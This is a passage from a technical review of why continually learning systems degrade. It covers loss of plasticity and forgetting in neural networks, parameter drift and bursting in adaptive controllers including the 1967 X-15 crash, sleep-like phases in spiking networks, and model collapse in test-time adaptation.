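As in selective weight reinitialisation, a weight's utility estimates its effect on the loss. In the main experiments, utility is a running average of −gradient × weight. The algorithm divides it by the largest utility in the network and passes the result through an S-shaped curve to get a number between 0 and 1. Weights with higher numbers receive less of both the gradient and the noise, so useful weights change less.

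The protection is only partial. On that curve, a weight with no measured usefulness gets a utility of 0.5 and receives 50% of the full update. The most useful weight gets a utility of 0.73 and receives 27%, so it still changes about half as readily. The utility also depends on recent data, so a weight that matters only to an old task gradually loses its protection.

Elsayed and Mahmood ran each method 20 times. A version of their method with weight decay maintained its accuracy over 200 rearrangements of the MNIST pixels. It also kept improving when the labels of CIFAR-10 images were shuffled 400 times, whereas AdamW, a version of Adam with weight decay, levelled off slightly above 40%. The method matched or beat its competitors across all the problems. In reinforcement learning tests on simulated robots, averaged over 40 runs, an adaptive version kept improving where PPO with Adam collapsed.

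This is good evidence that one method can address both problems over hundreds of changes, at least in small networks. But the main measure of forgetting was accuracy on each new task, on the assumption that a network that kept useful features would improve over time. A network can keep useful features and still lose its old answers. For example, a household robot might learn each new floor faster because it still recognises doors and stairs, yet be unable to find the kitchen on a floor it learned earlier.

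### Resets combined with weight averaging

The method of Cho and colleagues is designed for systems that store many old examples but cannot afford frequent retraining. For each new task, it works as follows:

1. It saves the current weights and trains briefly on the new data and the stored examples.
2. It scores each weight by the size and consistency of its recent gradients, and leaves the top 20% alone.
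3. It moves every other weight halfway back to its saved value.
4. It continues training and keeps a running average of the weights, which becomes the starting point for the next task.

Unlike most resets, step 3 restores old values instead of drawing random ones. On CIFAR-100 with 200 stored images per class, plain replay reached 71.6% accuracy. Accuracy was 70.8% with only the reset added, 72.3% with only averaging, and 73.6% with both. Cho and colleagues conclude that the reset mainly serves to make the averaging effective. Because the reset alone brought no gain in this test, the results are only weak evidence that it restores plasticity.

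The researchers also tested the method on an instruction-tuned Llama 3.2 model with over a billion parameters. The model learned eight tasks in turn, and its accuracy was 2% to 9% higher than that of methods that train a separate model for each task and then merge the models.

Eight tasks are too few to show whether the method prevents a slow loss of plasticity. In Dohare and colleagues' growing CIFAR-100 experiment, the continually trained network outperformed fresh ones for about the first eight stages. In Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues' language-rotation experiment, a 314-million-parameter model became steadily better at learning Vietnamese for well over 100 tasks. Short tests can also fail to separate good methods from bad ones. *Continual Learning Mechanisms Compose for Long-Horizon Memorization* (2026) compared 90 combinations of methods, and pilot runs of five tasks barely distinguished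 them. The search therefore started with ten tasks, and only the ten best combinations continued to 100.

### Evidence from factories and driving

Manufacturers often cannot keep old data because there is too much of it or because rules restrict its use. In *Slowing Down Forgetting in Continual Learning*, Janetzky, Schlagenhauf and colleagues (2026) therefore reconstruct approximate training examples from the network's own weights and mix them with new data. This is possible because gradient training tends towards solutions that partly memorise the examples. The researchers report large gains on public datasets, on measurements from a high-volume precision-machining process at Bosch, and on streaming data from Bosch machines.

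These gains are evidence about forgetting. To detect a loss of plasticity, the researchers would also have to update the model many times and then compare it with a fresh one on the newest data. Reconstruction may also not satisfy rules against keeping data, since an earlier version of the work (2024) calls its technique a "dataset reconstruction attack".

Simple replay has also worked on industrial data. In *Replay-Driven Continual Learning for the Industrial Internet of Things*, Sen, Nielsen and colleagues (2023) varied how much past data they mixed into each update. On data from Bosch machine tools, replaying 20% was enough to prevent catastrophic forgetting. The models predicted anomalies in new data well whether all or none of the past data was replayed.

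An update can also make a system worse in a way that backward transfer, the usual measure of forgetting, does not detect. Backward transfer compares a model's final performance on a task with its performance just after learning that task. *ContinualDrive* (2026) repeatedly updated a driving planner and tested it in a simulator where its decisions affected what happened next. Over 12 runs, backward transfer was close to zero (−0.007), which suggests no forgetting, yet the final planner scored 0.135 lower than the original. Nearly all of this loss was present as soon as the planner had trained on each type of scenario, so backward transfer did not count it. In the main run, the first update alone caused between 44% and 93% of the loss, so that share cannot have built up over many tasks.

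### Retraining from scratch

Periodic retraining from scratch avoids loss of plasticity because each new model starts with fresh weights. It also avoids forgetting if the developers still have the old data. Cho and colleagues compared retraining with continued training on CIFAR-100, giving each method the new classes and the same stored share of the old data. The table shows average accuracy.

| Old data stored | Retraining from scratch | Continued training with replay | Resets and averaging |
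|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 46.2% | 48.6% | 52.2% |
| 20% | 64.7% | 66.1% | 67.3% |
| 40% | 70.0% | 71.6% | 74.5% |
| 60% | 76.0% | 73.3% | 76.0% |
| 80% | 78.9% | 75.7% | 77.7% |

With little old data, continued training did better because the existing weights held information that was missing from the stored examples. Retraining overtook plain replay with 60% of the old data and was the best method with 80%. The comparison covers only ten groups of classes, so a slow loss of plasticity could favour retraining more over a longer run.

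The computation needed for retraining grows quickly, however. If data arrive in ten equal portions and developers retrain after each one, with a single pass through everything collected so far, they process 1 + 2 + … + 10 = 55 portions. Continued training that replays a fifth of the earlier data each time processes 19. Even developers who keep all their data may not need to start again, since Verwimp and colleagues matched a newly trained network with less computation. They saved some of it by sampling the very easiest and very hardest old images a tenth as often as the others. Balancing old and new images in each training batch made no difference.

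Retraining suits organisations that need to check a model before they use it. *Quantifying structural stability of transparent models for general insurance pricing* (2026) notes that frequent changes to a live model may be difficult in a heavily regulated industry such as insurance. Retraining is less practical for small devices that must adapt quickly, because sending data to a remote computer and waiting for a new model takes time and energy (*Hypnos*, 2026).

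Developers can also let a system keep learning but release its updates only after testing them. *From Data to Valves* (2026), which describes a learning controller for heating and ventilation, recommends nightly scoring of the exact file that will replace the live model. The software also will not start if a saved model does not fit the expected design. Otherwise it might restart from random weights without warning, and the controller would seem to work while its outputs were noise.

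## Why can an adaptive controller run well for a long time and then misbehave?

An adaptive controller learns about a machine while steering it, so it has to act on each update immediately. While the machine runs steadily, the controller's estimates can drift unnoticed until a change in conditions exposes the errors in a burst of erratic behaviour. Control engineers described this in the 1980s, and a 1997 proof shows that it affects a wide class of learning rules, not just badly designed ones.

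### Estimating a machine while steering it

An adaptive controller estimates a machine's parameters from past commands and responses, and works out the next command from the latest estimates. For a single parameter, the basic update rule in Hovd and Bitmead, in *Directional Leakage and Parameter Drift*, is

new estimate = old estimate + input × error ÷ (c + input²)

The predicted output is the old estimate times the input, and the error is the measured output minus this prediction. The positive constant c keeps the steps from becoming too large. The rule is a form of gradient descent.

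The household robot, which could not tell motor strength from floor drag in the hallway, might use the model

acceleration = strength × motor command − drag × speed

At a steady speed of 1 with a command of 0.5, this gives zero acceleration whether strength and drag are 2 and 1 or 4 and 2. Turning the motor off for a few moments would show which pair is correct, because the acceleration would be −1 with the first pair and −2 with the second.

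Persistent excitation means that the input stays varied enough, for long enough, to determine every parameter. With two inputs, there must be a window of T updates and a positive number δ such that, in every such window,

sum of (a × first input + b × second input)² ≥ δ

for all a and b with a² + b² = 1. In the hallway, the inputs are always 0.5 and −1, so the sum is zero when a is 0.894 and b is 0.447. The data contain no information about changes to the estimates in that direction.

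Good control tends to remove the variation that estimation needs. The more steadily a controller holds the robot's speed, the more alike its measurements become. Hovd and Bitmead note that an input made of m sine waves can determine 2m parameters, but a constant input can determine only one. They simulated a machine with two parameters under a constant input. The estimates quickly reached values that gave the right ratio of output to input, then drifted among other pairs that gave the same ratio.

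### Slow drift and sudden bursts

Anderson (1985), in *Adaptive systems, lack of persistency of excitation and bursting phenomena*, showed that several widely used estimation methods could produce bursts that then died away. Anderson attributed the bursts to a lack of persistent excitation and suggested adding inputs that contain many frequencies. Kokotovic, Riedle and Praly (1985) described a slow drift instability that does not occur in feedback systems with fixed parameters.

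España and Praly (1993), in *On the Global Dynamics of Adaptive Systems*, analysed a very simple case in detail. The controller has one parameter to estimate and tries to hold the output at a target:

output = (true parameter − estimate) × previous output + target + disturbance

After each step, it adds this amount to the estimate:

previous output × (output − target) ÷ (1 + previous output²)

Suppose the target is 0, the disturbance is always 0.01 and the estimate starts out correct. The output settles at 0.01, and each update raises the estimate by about 0.0001. The update multiplies the output by itself, so any steady nonzero output raises the estimate. As the estimate rises, it becomes less accurate, but the control appears to improve because the output falls from 0.01 towards 0.005.

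After about 23,000 updates, the estimate is too high by 1. After that, the controller overcorrects so strongly that each swing of the output is larger than the one before. Once the swings are much larger than the disturbance, they give good information about the parameter, so the estimate falls back. The swings then die out and the drift begins again. España and Praly found that the burst and recovery are short, while the quiet drift between bursts can last a very long time.

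They also showed that persistent excitation does not prevent bursts if the signal is too weak. A constant nonzero target is enough to determine this system's one parameter, and the estimate then drifts towards a fixed value that is too high by the disturbance divided by the target. With a disturbance of 0.01 and a target of 0.1, the error is 0.1, which is harmless. With a target of 0.005, the error would be 2, which is in the unstable range, so the system bursts before the estimate can settle.

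### Why a better learning rule does not solve the problem

Tsakalis (1997), in *Bursting Scenaria in Adaptive Algorithms*, traces bursting to the goal of fitting the data as closely as possible, whatever rule the controller uses to do so. The proof covers every learning rule that meets four conditions:

1. The estimates depend only on measurements made so far.
2. If the input is persistently exciting and one set of parameter values fits the data exactly, the estimates converge to those values from any starting point.
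3. The estimates change at a limited speed as long as the signals stay within limits.
4. The estimates stay within a bounded range that is known to contain the true values.

The second condition allows a small disturbance to make the estimates completely wrong, even though each of the four seems reasonable and an engineer might well demand them all.

Take a machine with one parameter, whose true value is 1:

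output = 1 × input + disturbance

Suppose the disturbance, which is never larger than 0.01, stays at 0.01 while the input stays at 0.001. Every output is then 0.011, which is 11 × 0.001. An undisturbed machine with a parameter of 11 would produce the same data, so the second condition forces the estimate towards 11. The error is never larger than the disturbance, and it shrinks as the estimate gets worse.

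Now the disturbance stops and the input jumps to 1. The output is 1, but the prediction is 11, so the error is 10, a thousand times the largest disturbance. The third condition prevents the estimate from returning to 1 instantly. With Hovd and Bitmead's rule and c = 1, the estimate takes about 700,000 updates to drift halfway to 11. After the jump, the error halves with every update and is below 0.01 after ten. The input can then drop back to 0.001, and the cycle can repeat forever.

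Smaller disturbances do not make the worst burst much smaller. If the disturbance is at most 0.001, an input of 0.0001 still leads the estimate to 11. Tsakalis proves that the worst error that can keep recurring is

largest input × largest possible error in the estimate + largest disturbance

As the disturbance shrinks to zero, only the last term disappears. The allowed range of estimates sets the size of the burst.

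This is a worst case, in which a disturbance keeps pushing in one direction while the input stays tiny. The proof shows that such conditions exist, but not that they are common. Random noise that averages zero would not drive the estimate steadily to 11.

When the controller's own commands depend on the estimates, a wrong estimate can also make the machine unstable. Tsakalis simulated a controller that repeatedly ran for 85 time units with a small target signal and a disturbance, then for 15 units with a larger target signal and no disturbance. During the 85-unit phases, the estimates drifted to values that made the system unstable. Large bursts followed at the start of the 15-unit phases and did not fade over time.

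If the true parameter can change, bursts can occur without a disturbance. While the input is zero, the output is zero whatever the parameter is, so the parameter can move from 1 to 5 without affecting the data. The error appears when the input returns. Tsakalis proves that this can happen however slowly the parameter moves.

### What the remedies cost

Engineers can pull the estimates towards a default, ignore small errors, bound the estimates or add a test signal to the input. The table applies each remedy to the one-parameter machine, with the same update rule and c = 1, and gives the error when the input jumps to 1. In the first case, the disturbance pushes the estimate as before. In the second, there is no disturbance, but the true parameter moves slowly from 1 to 5 while the input is otherwise zero.

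| Remedy | Setting | Error after disturbance | Error after parameter moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 10 | 4 |
| Leakage | 1% of the way to 0 at each update | 1 | 5 |
| Dead zone | no update if error is below 0.02 | 0 | 4 |
| Bounds | estimate kept between 0 and 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Test signal | input alternates between 0.1 and −0.1 | at most 0.1 | almost 0 |

**Leakage** pulls every estimate a little towards a default value at each update, as L2 regularisation pulls a network's weights towards zero. It stops the drift to 11, but during quiet periods the estimate moves to the default. Hovd and Bitmead remark that the default will describe the machine accurately only with a good deal of luck. Leakage also biases the estimate in normal use. With a steady input of 1, the estimate in this example settles at 0.98 instead of 1.

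They therefore propose directional leakage, which applies the pull only in directions about which the data contain no information. They tested it in simulation on a machine with five unknown parameters and a target signal that could determine only four. Over 2 million samples, the estimates drifted without leakage but not with it. Control was equally good in both runs, so the test shows that the method stopped drift but not that it prevented a burst.

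Dead zones stop all updates while the error is below a threshold. To set the threshold, the engineer has to know roughly how large the disturbances are, and the controller stops refining its estimates once they are good enough to keep the error below it. In Tsakalis's simulation, the disturbance was at most 0.5 and the threshold was 0.6. The bursts became much smaller, but the error in the active phases still reached nearly 2.

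**Bounds**, which engineers call projection, limit the size of a burst but don't prevent it, and the engineer must know a safe range in advance. Tsakalis also tested bounds that narrow during use by ruling out parameter values that could not fit the data even with the largest assumed disturbance. This kept later bursts small without the dead zone's loss of accuracy. The first burst was as large as with fixed bounds because the controller did not yet have enough information to narrow the range. If a disturbance exceeds the assumed maximum, the bounds can become inconsistent and the algorithm has to restart.

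When the true parameters also move, dead zones no longer guarantee small errors, and Tsakalis expects narrowing bounds to have the same weakness. Fixed bounds still limit the burst, but only to the width of the whole allowed range. Leakage leaves an error as large as the distance between the new true value and the default that it pulls the estimate toward.

**Test signals** are the only remedy here that supplies the missing information, so they can also help when the parameters move. But they disturb the machine. The household robot would have to keep speeding up and slowing down slightly in an empty hallway. A weaker signal disturbs it less but allows larger errors in the estimates, because a disturbance of 0.01 that alternates in step with a signal of 0.1 can shift the estimate by 0.1. Tsakalis suggests that the best achievable error is about as large as the worst disturbance, and considers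 the choice of signal the main unsolved problem.

### The X-15 crash of 1967

An early adaptive controller contributed to the fatal crash of an X-15, a rocket-powered research aircraft that NASA and the US Air Force flew to the edge of space. The official accounts do not, however, describe a burst of the kind that Tsakalis analysed. The controller, the MH-96, was fitted to one of the three X-15s. It adjusted its gains, which set how strongly the control surfaces responded to errors in the aircraft's rotation. According to NASA's *Experience with the X-15 Adaptive Flight Control System* (1971), it raised each gain until the controls were about to oscillate, and was designed to hold it there.

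Tests on a ground simulator showed a problem similar to bursting. When there was little motion, the gains drifted too high, and the controls shook briefly once a movement was large enough to take up the slack in the mechanism. Engineers mostly stopped the shaking by limiting servo speed and making the gains fall faster.

On 15 November 1967, an electrical fault in an experiment disturbed the aircraft's systems about a minute after launch. The aircraft later turned away from its flight path and went into a spin at 230,000 feet. The pilot, Michael Adams, recovered from the spin at 118,000 feet, but the MH-96 then began to oscillate. According to NASA's *Michael J. Adams*, the oscillation prevented the system from reducing the pitch gain as the air grew denser. The control surfaces swung back and forth at their maximum speed. The aircraft began to break up 17 seconds later, and Adams was killed.

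NASA's biography of Adams says the MH-96 caused the break-up. *The Human Factors of an Early Space Accident*, by Barshi, Statler and Orr, also attributes the break-up to the oscillations and adds that the system had a known tendency to oscillate near maximum gain. But it identifies the electrical fault as the trigger, and concludes that the flight could very likely have been saved if ground controllers had aborted it when they saw signs of malfunction.

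The gains were high because the system was designed to raise them in thin air, where the control surfaces have little effect, not because they had drifted unnoticed over a long period. The whole flight lasted less than five minutes. The crash shows that an adaptive controller can make an emergency worse, but it is not evidence about instability after long operation. The system had flown 65 times, and NASA's 1971 report rates it above the fixed-gain systems of the other two aircraft for flights outside the atmosphere. *A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident* (Dennehy, Orr and colleagues, 2014) describes the crash as the only aerospace accident to have killed the crew of a vehicle with an adaptive flight control system.

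### Which results apply to neural networks

España and Praly point out that bursts can occur in any system, not just a controller, whose parameters depend on signals the system itself generates. That would include a reinforcement-learning agent. This shows that bursts are possible in networks, but not how often they happen in practice.

Tsakalis's proof requires a model whose output is a weighted sum of its inputs. A neural network qualifies if its hidden layers are frozen and only its output weights keep learning, because the hidden units' outputs then act as the inputs. If the learning rule also meets the four conditions, the proof applies. An output weight could drift while its hidden unit is almost inactive for months, then cause a large error when the unit becomes active.

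The proof does not cover a deep network that trains all its layers. Its second condition assumes that sufficiently varied data can determine a single correct setting of the weights, but in such a network many settings produce the same outputs, however varied the data. A network that has lost plasticity may also fail to fit new data at all, whereas the estimators in the proof recover as soon as the data are informative.

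Adaptive control is only an analogy for what happened to the simulated ant. Shrinking exploration noise made the ant's data less varied, as good control does. But the evidence does not suggest hidden errors in the weights, and the ant did not recover.

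## Why do some brain-like networks start responding to noise, and does a sleep phase help?

Some networks modelled on the brain learn by strengthening connections between units that are active together. The simplest such rule sets no limit on the strengthening, so after long training even random noise can activate the units. Sleep-like phases have kept small simulated networks stable, but the main experiments did not compare these phases with simpler ways of limiting connection strength.

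### Spiking networks and Hebbian learning

In a spiking network, units send each other brief pulses, called spikes, instead of numbers. Each unit adds up the weighted spikes it receives, while the total slowly leaks away. When the total reaches a threshold, the unit sends a spike and the total drops. Chips built this way can run on very little power. To learn on such a chip, a network needs local rules, which change each connection using only information available at its two ends. Backpropagation is not local, because it carries errors back through the whole network.

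The classic local rule is Hebbian learning:

change in weight = learning rate × sending unit's activity × receiving unit's activity

Suppose the sending unit's activity is always 1, the receiving unit's activity equals the weight, and the learning rate is 0.01. Each step then raises the weight by 1%. The larger weight makes the receiving unit more active, which makes the next increase larger. After 1,000 steps, the weight is about 21,000 times its original size (1.01¹⁰⁰⁰). A fixed upper limit would stop the growth, but a connection at the limit could not get any stronger.

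Oja's rule, which the Finnish computer scientist Erkki Oja published in 1982, adds a term that grows faster than the Hebbian one:

change in weight = learning rate × output × (input − output × weight)

In the same example, a weight of 0.5 rises by 0.00375 at the next step, a weight of 2 falls by 0.06, and a weight of 1 does not change. With many inputs, the rule brings the norm of the unit's weights to 1. The rule is still local because it uses only the connection's own weight and the activity at its two ends.

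The norm of a unit's weights also determines how strongly the unit responds to noise. If every input receives independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, the weighted sum has a standard deviation of 0.1 × the norm. For a unit with a threshold of 1 and a norm of 1, the threshold is ten standard deviations away, so noise practically never activates it. If the norm grows to 10, the noise exceeds the threshold about 16% of the time.

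### The Los Alamos experiment

In 2020, researchers at Los Alamos National Laboratory ran into this problem while simulating a spiking network that learned to represent images. Watkins, Kim and colleagues, in *Using Sinusoidally-Modulated Noise as a Surrogate for Slow-Wave Sleep*, gave the network a task called dictionary learning. The network had to find a set of small visual features from which it could rebuild any image by adding a few of them together. One layer of units represented the features, and another represented the error, which is the image minus the rebuilt version. The learning rule was Hebbian:

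change in feature = learning rate × feature unit's activity × error

When only one feature unit is active, this rule has the same form as Oja's rule, because the rebuilt image is the unit's output times its weights, but the output comes from a feedback loop between the two layers. Doubling a feature and halving its unit's activity gives the same rebuilt image, so the error does not determine how large the feature should be. If the unit always responds slightly too weakly, the remaining error enlarges the feature at every step. This is a likely reason for the growth, which Watkins and colleagues do not explain. An earlier version without spikes avoided the problem by rescaling all the features to a fixed norm, a non-local operation on the whole table of weights.

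In the spiking network, the features looked reasonable at first, but their norms kept growing until random noise could activate the units, which then fired continuously. The error units also became persistently active, and the features became meaningless.

The researchers then ran the network with periods of simulated sleep. They replaced the images with random noise whose strength rose and fell in a sine wave, to imitate the slow waves of deep sleep, and kept the same units and learning rule. If a unit responded to the noise, its feature shrank, and over successive sleep periods the unit stopped responding. The learning rule averages activity over about 100 milliseconds. Fast-changing noise would largely cancel out over that time, leaving mainly the feature that the unit had wrongly added, which the rule would then shrink.

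With sleep, units fired only for some natural images and rarely for noise. The average error fell, and the rebuilt images steadily improved. Both versions started from the same random weights and used the same learning rates, so the sleep periods probably made the difference. But Watkins and colleagues illustrate the result with representative units and give no accuracy figure or number of runs. They also had too little computing power to continue until the features settled, so the experiment does not show that the network would stay stable indefinitely. They did not report runs with steady noise or ordinary weight decay, either of which might have worked as well.

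The laboratory's press release, *Artificial brains may need sleep too* (2020), goes further than the paper. It predicts that androids "will almost certainly need" rest, although the experiment tested only one network design. It also reports that sleep restored stability, but the paper compares separate runs with and without sleep and does not show sleep stabilising a network that had already become unstable. The release describes dictionary learning as classifying objects, but the network only rebuilt images.

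Garrett Kenyon, one of the researchers, cautions in the release that most AI researchers never encounter this problem, because they can use operations across the whole network to control its overall sensitivity. Weights also grow in networks trained by gradients, but developers can rescale them directly.

### Sleep with local learning and with gradients

In *Sleep-Based Homeostatic Regularization for Stabilizing Spike-Timing-Dependent Plasticity in Recurrent Spiking Neural Networks*, Massey, Hubin and colleagues (2026) later measured the effect of sleep on accuracy. They used a local rule that strengthens a connection if the sending unit fires shortly before the receiving one, and weakens it if the sending unit fires shortly afterwards. Their network had 200 excitatory units with connections among themselves, so a stronger connection could lead to more firing and further strengthening. Its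 50 inhibitory units did not prevent this runaway growth.

During sleep, the network received no images, and internal noise made its units fire. The learning rule stayed on, and each weight also moved towards a target size of 0.2:

new weight = 0.2 × (old weight ÷ 0.2)^0.9997

If nothing else changed them, 1,000 such steps would reduce weights of 0.8 and 0.4 to about 0.56 and 0.33. Larger weights shrink more but stay larger than the others, so the network can retain some of what it has learned.

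In a test with noisy images of four shapes, average accuracy was 95% with sleep and 43% without it. Massey and colleagues then used four sets of small images, each with ten classes, and tried eleven amounts of sleep with five runs each. They trained a second spiking network, using gradients from a smooth approximation to the spikes, and gave it sleep periods too. The table shows their statistical estimates converted into accuracy on a typical dataset.

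| Sleep as a share of training | Local learning rule | Gradient training |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 25% | 82% |
| 10% | 61% | 82% |
| 20% | 62% | 82% |
| 30% | 44% | 82% |
| 100% | 42% | 82% |

Every amount of sleep helped the network with the local rule, and 10% to 20% worked best, but it was still far less accurate than the network trained with gradients. Sleep neither helped nor harmed the gradient-trained network.

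The difference does not come only from the learning rule, because the two networks also differed in their connections, their input format and how the researchers scored them. Each run used only 6,000 training images, so the gradient-trained network had little time to develop problems that sleep might fix. The sleep phase combined shrinking weights, noise and continued learning, and Massey and colleagues did not test these separately, so shrinking the weights may account for most of the benefit.

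### Why repair might need time offline

Besides exposing oversensitive units, noise can let each part of a system measure how much it dominates the rest. *Why do continual physical learners need sleep?* (Elmeligy, Pashine and Schwarz, 2026) uses noise this way in a simulated network of springs, not neurons. In each task, a force on one spring has to produce a specified tension in another, and training adjusts the stiffness of the other springs.

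The researchers define a spring's dominance, f, as the share of a load applied across it that the spring itself carries. Its plasticity is f × (1 − f), which limits how much a small relative change in stiffness can alter the network's response. If two springs side by side share a load equally, each has an f of 0.5 and their total plasticity is 0.5. If one becomes nine times as stiff as the other, their f values become 0.9 and 0.1, and their total plasticity falls to 0.18. In a given network, the f values always add up to the same number, so one spring can gain dominance only if others lose it.

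In 50 simulated networks, continued training made the shares more unequal and the networks worse at learning new tasks. To repair them, the researchers shook each network with random internal forces. During this shaking, a spring's average energy is proportional to its share, so its own stretching can determine whether it softens or stiffens. During a task, however, the springs in use also store energy from the task. This makes them appear more dominant than they are, so the repair rule softens the springs required for the task. Repairing the networks between tasks removed this interference and improved learning. The repair may also alter responses to earlier tasks, because the rule does not depend on those tasks.

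### Sleep-like replay against forgetting

Sleep phases can also reduce catastrophic forgetting without the old training examples that ordinary replay uses. In *Sleep-like unsupervised replay reduces catastrophic forgetting in artificial neural networks* (2022), Tadros, Krishnan and colleagues trained networks by backpropagation on five pairs of image classes in turn. After each pair, they temporarily turned the units into on–off switches and fed in noise, with each pixel's chance of being on set by its average brightness in past images. A local rule strengthened a connection when its two units were active one after the other, and weakened it when only the receiving unit was active.

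The next table shows final accuracy across all ten classes, averaged over five runs. The stored examples were 0.75% of the old data.

| Training | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| One pair after another | 19.5% | 19.0% |
| With sleep | 48.5% | 44.6% |
| With stored examples | 79.9% | 39.4% |
| With sleep and stored examples | 86.5% | 58.2% |
| All classes together | 98.0% | 72.4% |

Sleep therefore recovered old answers that the network seemed to have lost. In a smaller test, training on new images had made the old images activate the wrong output units. Sleep weakened the connections responsible, so the correct units responded most strongly again. A method that restricts weight changes and stores no old examples did much better than sleep alone on MNIST, reaching 77.0%, but it reached only 34.2% on CIFAR-10.

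Sleep helped these networks, which learned by gradients when awake, but it did not help the gradient-trained network of Massey and colleagues. The results do not conflict, because the studies used different sleep phases and only one tested memory of earlier tasks. Tadros and colleagues applied a local learning rule during sleep and then tested that memory. Massey and colleagues only added noise and shrank the weights, and their network had no earlier tasks to recover.

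*Sleep prevents catastrophic forgetting in spiking neural networks* (Golden, Delanois and colleagues, 2022) reports a similar benefit in a network that learned by local rules throughout. The network steered a simulated forager towards rewarded patterns and away from punished ones; moving at random would score 0.5. After learning one task it scored 0.70, but training on a second task reduced this to 0.52. When short periods of sleep alternated with the second round of training, it scored 0.70 on the old task and 0.68 on the new one. The researchers think sleep has to come before new training weakens the old connections so much that noise can no longer reactivate them.

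A separate sleep phase is not always necessary. Zhang, Zhang and Xu (2026), in *Replay in the Silent Degrees of Freedom*, built a network in which only 10% of each hidden layer's units can be active for any one image. While the network processes new images, it also trains on stored old ones, changing only hidden-layer connections that the current images leave unused. Units that have just fired cannot fire in the next round, which frees more connections. On MNIST digits learned in pairs, the network reached 91.6% accuracy, beating the best schedule with offline phases by 2.6 points in one comparison and 0.3 points in another. The method took six times as long to run, and the researchers tested it only on small networks. It avoids the interference seen in the spring network by using different connections for old and new learning instead of different times.

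Language-model researchers also use the word "sleep", but for procedures that are not treatments for runaway Hebbian growth. Behrouz, Hashemi and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Need Sleep*, use it for transferring recent knowledge into newly activated parameters and then training the model on examples it has generated. In *Hippocampal consolidation without replay in fully fine-tuned networks* (2026), it means re-reading a finished task's data to work out which parts of the network's learning to protect.

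### What sleep does in the brain

The idea that sleep limits the growth of connections comes from neuroscience. According to the synaptic homeostasis hypothesis, which Giulio Tononi and Chiara Cirelli proposed in 2003, learning strengthens many synapses (the connections between neurons) while an animal is awake, and sleep then weakens them overall, which saves energy and leaves room for new learning. The review *Sleep EEG oscillations and synaptic plasticity in memory consolidation* cites a supporting study by de Vivo and colleagues in which about 80% of synapses in the cortex shrank during sleep.

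Tononi, Cirelli and others have since tested whether the rhythm of deep sleep causes such changes. In *Induction of cortical ON/OFF periods in awake mice fulfills sleep functions*, Driessen, Squarcio and colleagues (2025) kept mice awake for five hours. During the last half hour, they used light to make neurons in part of one hemisphere alternate between firing and silence, as in deep sleep. When the mice later slept, slow waves were weaker on that side, a sign that it needed less sleep. In mice examined before they could sleep, chemical markers of synaptic strength were also lower there. Reducing the neurons' firing by a similar amount without the alternation did not lower the need for sleep, so the alternation itself seems to matter in mice. The noise in the Los Alamos simulation also rose and fell, but there was no run with steady noise to show whether that mattered.

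Other findings fit the hypothesis less well. *A unified framework to model synaptic dynamics during the sleep–wake cycle* cites studies in which non-REM sleep, the stage that includes deep sleep, strengthened synapses. *Sleep pressure modulates single-neuron synapse number in zebrafish* notes that some experiments found no effect of sleep or waking on synaptic strength. In rats, deep sleep reduced the number of receptors at synapses, but *Slow-wave sleep drives sleep-dependent renormalization of synaptic AMPA receptor levels* found no link between the reduction and the amount of slow-wave activity. There is substantial evidence that sleep weakens many synapses, but it does not establish that this pattern holds in all brain regions.

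### Representational drift

Brain activity can also change for weeks without becoming unstable. In representational drift, the set of neurons that responds during a familiar task gradually changes while the animal's behaviour stays the same. Suppose a movement depends on the total activity of two neurons. If their activities shift from 3 and 1 to 1 and 3, the total is still 4 and the movement does not change. But a device that read only the first neuron would need recalibrating, because its signal would have fallen by two thirds.

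This resembles parameter drift in an adaptive controller, except that the controller's estimates become wrong while the two neurons still produce the right movement. Representational drift is therefore not in itself a sign of failure, and unlike runaway Hebbian growth, it can happen without an increase in activity.

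## What happens when a model learns from its own predictions?

Most of the systems described so far learn from labels, rewards or measurements. A deployed classifier often has none of these, but it can still learn from its own predictions. This tends to help for the first few hundred updates. In long tests, however, most such methods have ended up less accurate than the model they started from. The more durable methods repeatedly pull the model back towards its original state.

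### Learning without labels

In test-time adaptation, a trained model updates itself during use, learning only from unlabelled inputs. If dust settles on the household robot's camera, for example, the robot collects thousands of dusty pictures, but nobody tells it what they show. *Continual Test-Time Adaptation in Computer Vision* (Maharana, Mishra and colleagues, 2026) lists further differences from ordinary continual learning. The model cannot go back to its original training data, it sees each batch only once, and it gets no signal when conditions change. It also starts with abilities that its developers have already tested, and continued updates may destroy those abilities.

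*Tent* (Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues, 2020) introduced the method on which many later ones build. Tent makes a classifier more confident by lowering the entropy of its predictions. The formula for entropy is the same as for attention heads, −(sum of p × ln p), but p is now the probability of each class. This is reasonable because confident predictions are more often correct. For each batch, Tent recalculates the statistics in the network's batch-normalisation layers, then takes one gradient step on the scales and shifts that those layers apply. The scales and shifts make up less than 1% of the parameters.

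On ImageNet-C, a set of pictures with 15 kinds of artificial damage such as blur and snow, Tent's error rate was 44.0%, against 49.9% for recalculating the statistics alone. But the model restarted from its original weights for each kind and severity of damage, so this test could not reveal a slow decline.

### How confidence turns into error

Suppose the robot's classifier has two classes and gives a picture of a dog a 60% probability of being a cat. The entropy is 0.67 and would fall to 0.33 if that probability rose to 90%, so Tent raises the probability of the wrong answer.

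The change also affects other pictures, because they share the same parameters. Let the classifier give each picture a score z, with positive scores meaning cat and negative ones dog, and let p = 1 ÷ (1 + e⁻ᶻ) be the probability of cat. If Tent can adjust only a shift that it adds to every score, one gradient step is

change in shift = step size × average of z × p × (1 − p)

Each picture pulls the shift towards the class the model already favours. In the table, half the pictures show cats and half show dogs, and dust has raised every score by 0.5.

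| | Cats' score | Dogs' score | Pull from cats | Pull from dogs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light dust | 3.5 | −2.5 | 0.10 | −0.18 |
| Heavy dust | 1.5 | −0.5 | 0.22 | −0.12 |

With light dust, the dog pictures affect the shift more than the cat pictures do, so the shift falls until the scores are 3 for cats and −3 for dogs, and Tent has corrected for the dust. With heavy dust, the cat pictures have the larger effect. The classifier starts with every answer right, but at a step size of 1 the dogs' score becomes positive after seven updates, and every picture then pushes the shift up. Entropy approaches zero while accuracy stays at 50%, because the model can minimise entropy by confidently calling every picture a cat.

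Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues recognised that optimising a single prediction has a trivial solution of this kind, and tried to prevent it by optimising shared parameters over whole batches. The example shows that using batches is not always enough. *Entropy Minimization without Model Collapse* (2026) describes the same process in medical imaging. A change in the images makes groups from different classes drift and partly merge, and entropy minimisation then pushes predictions further towards the classes the model already predicts most.

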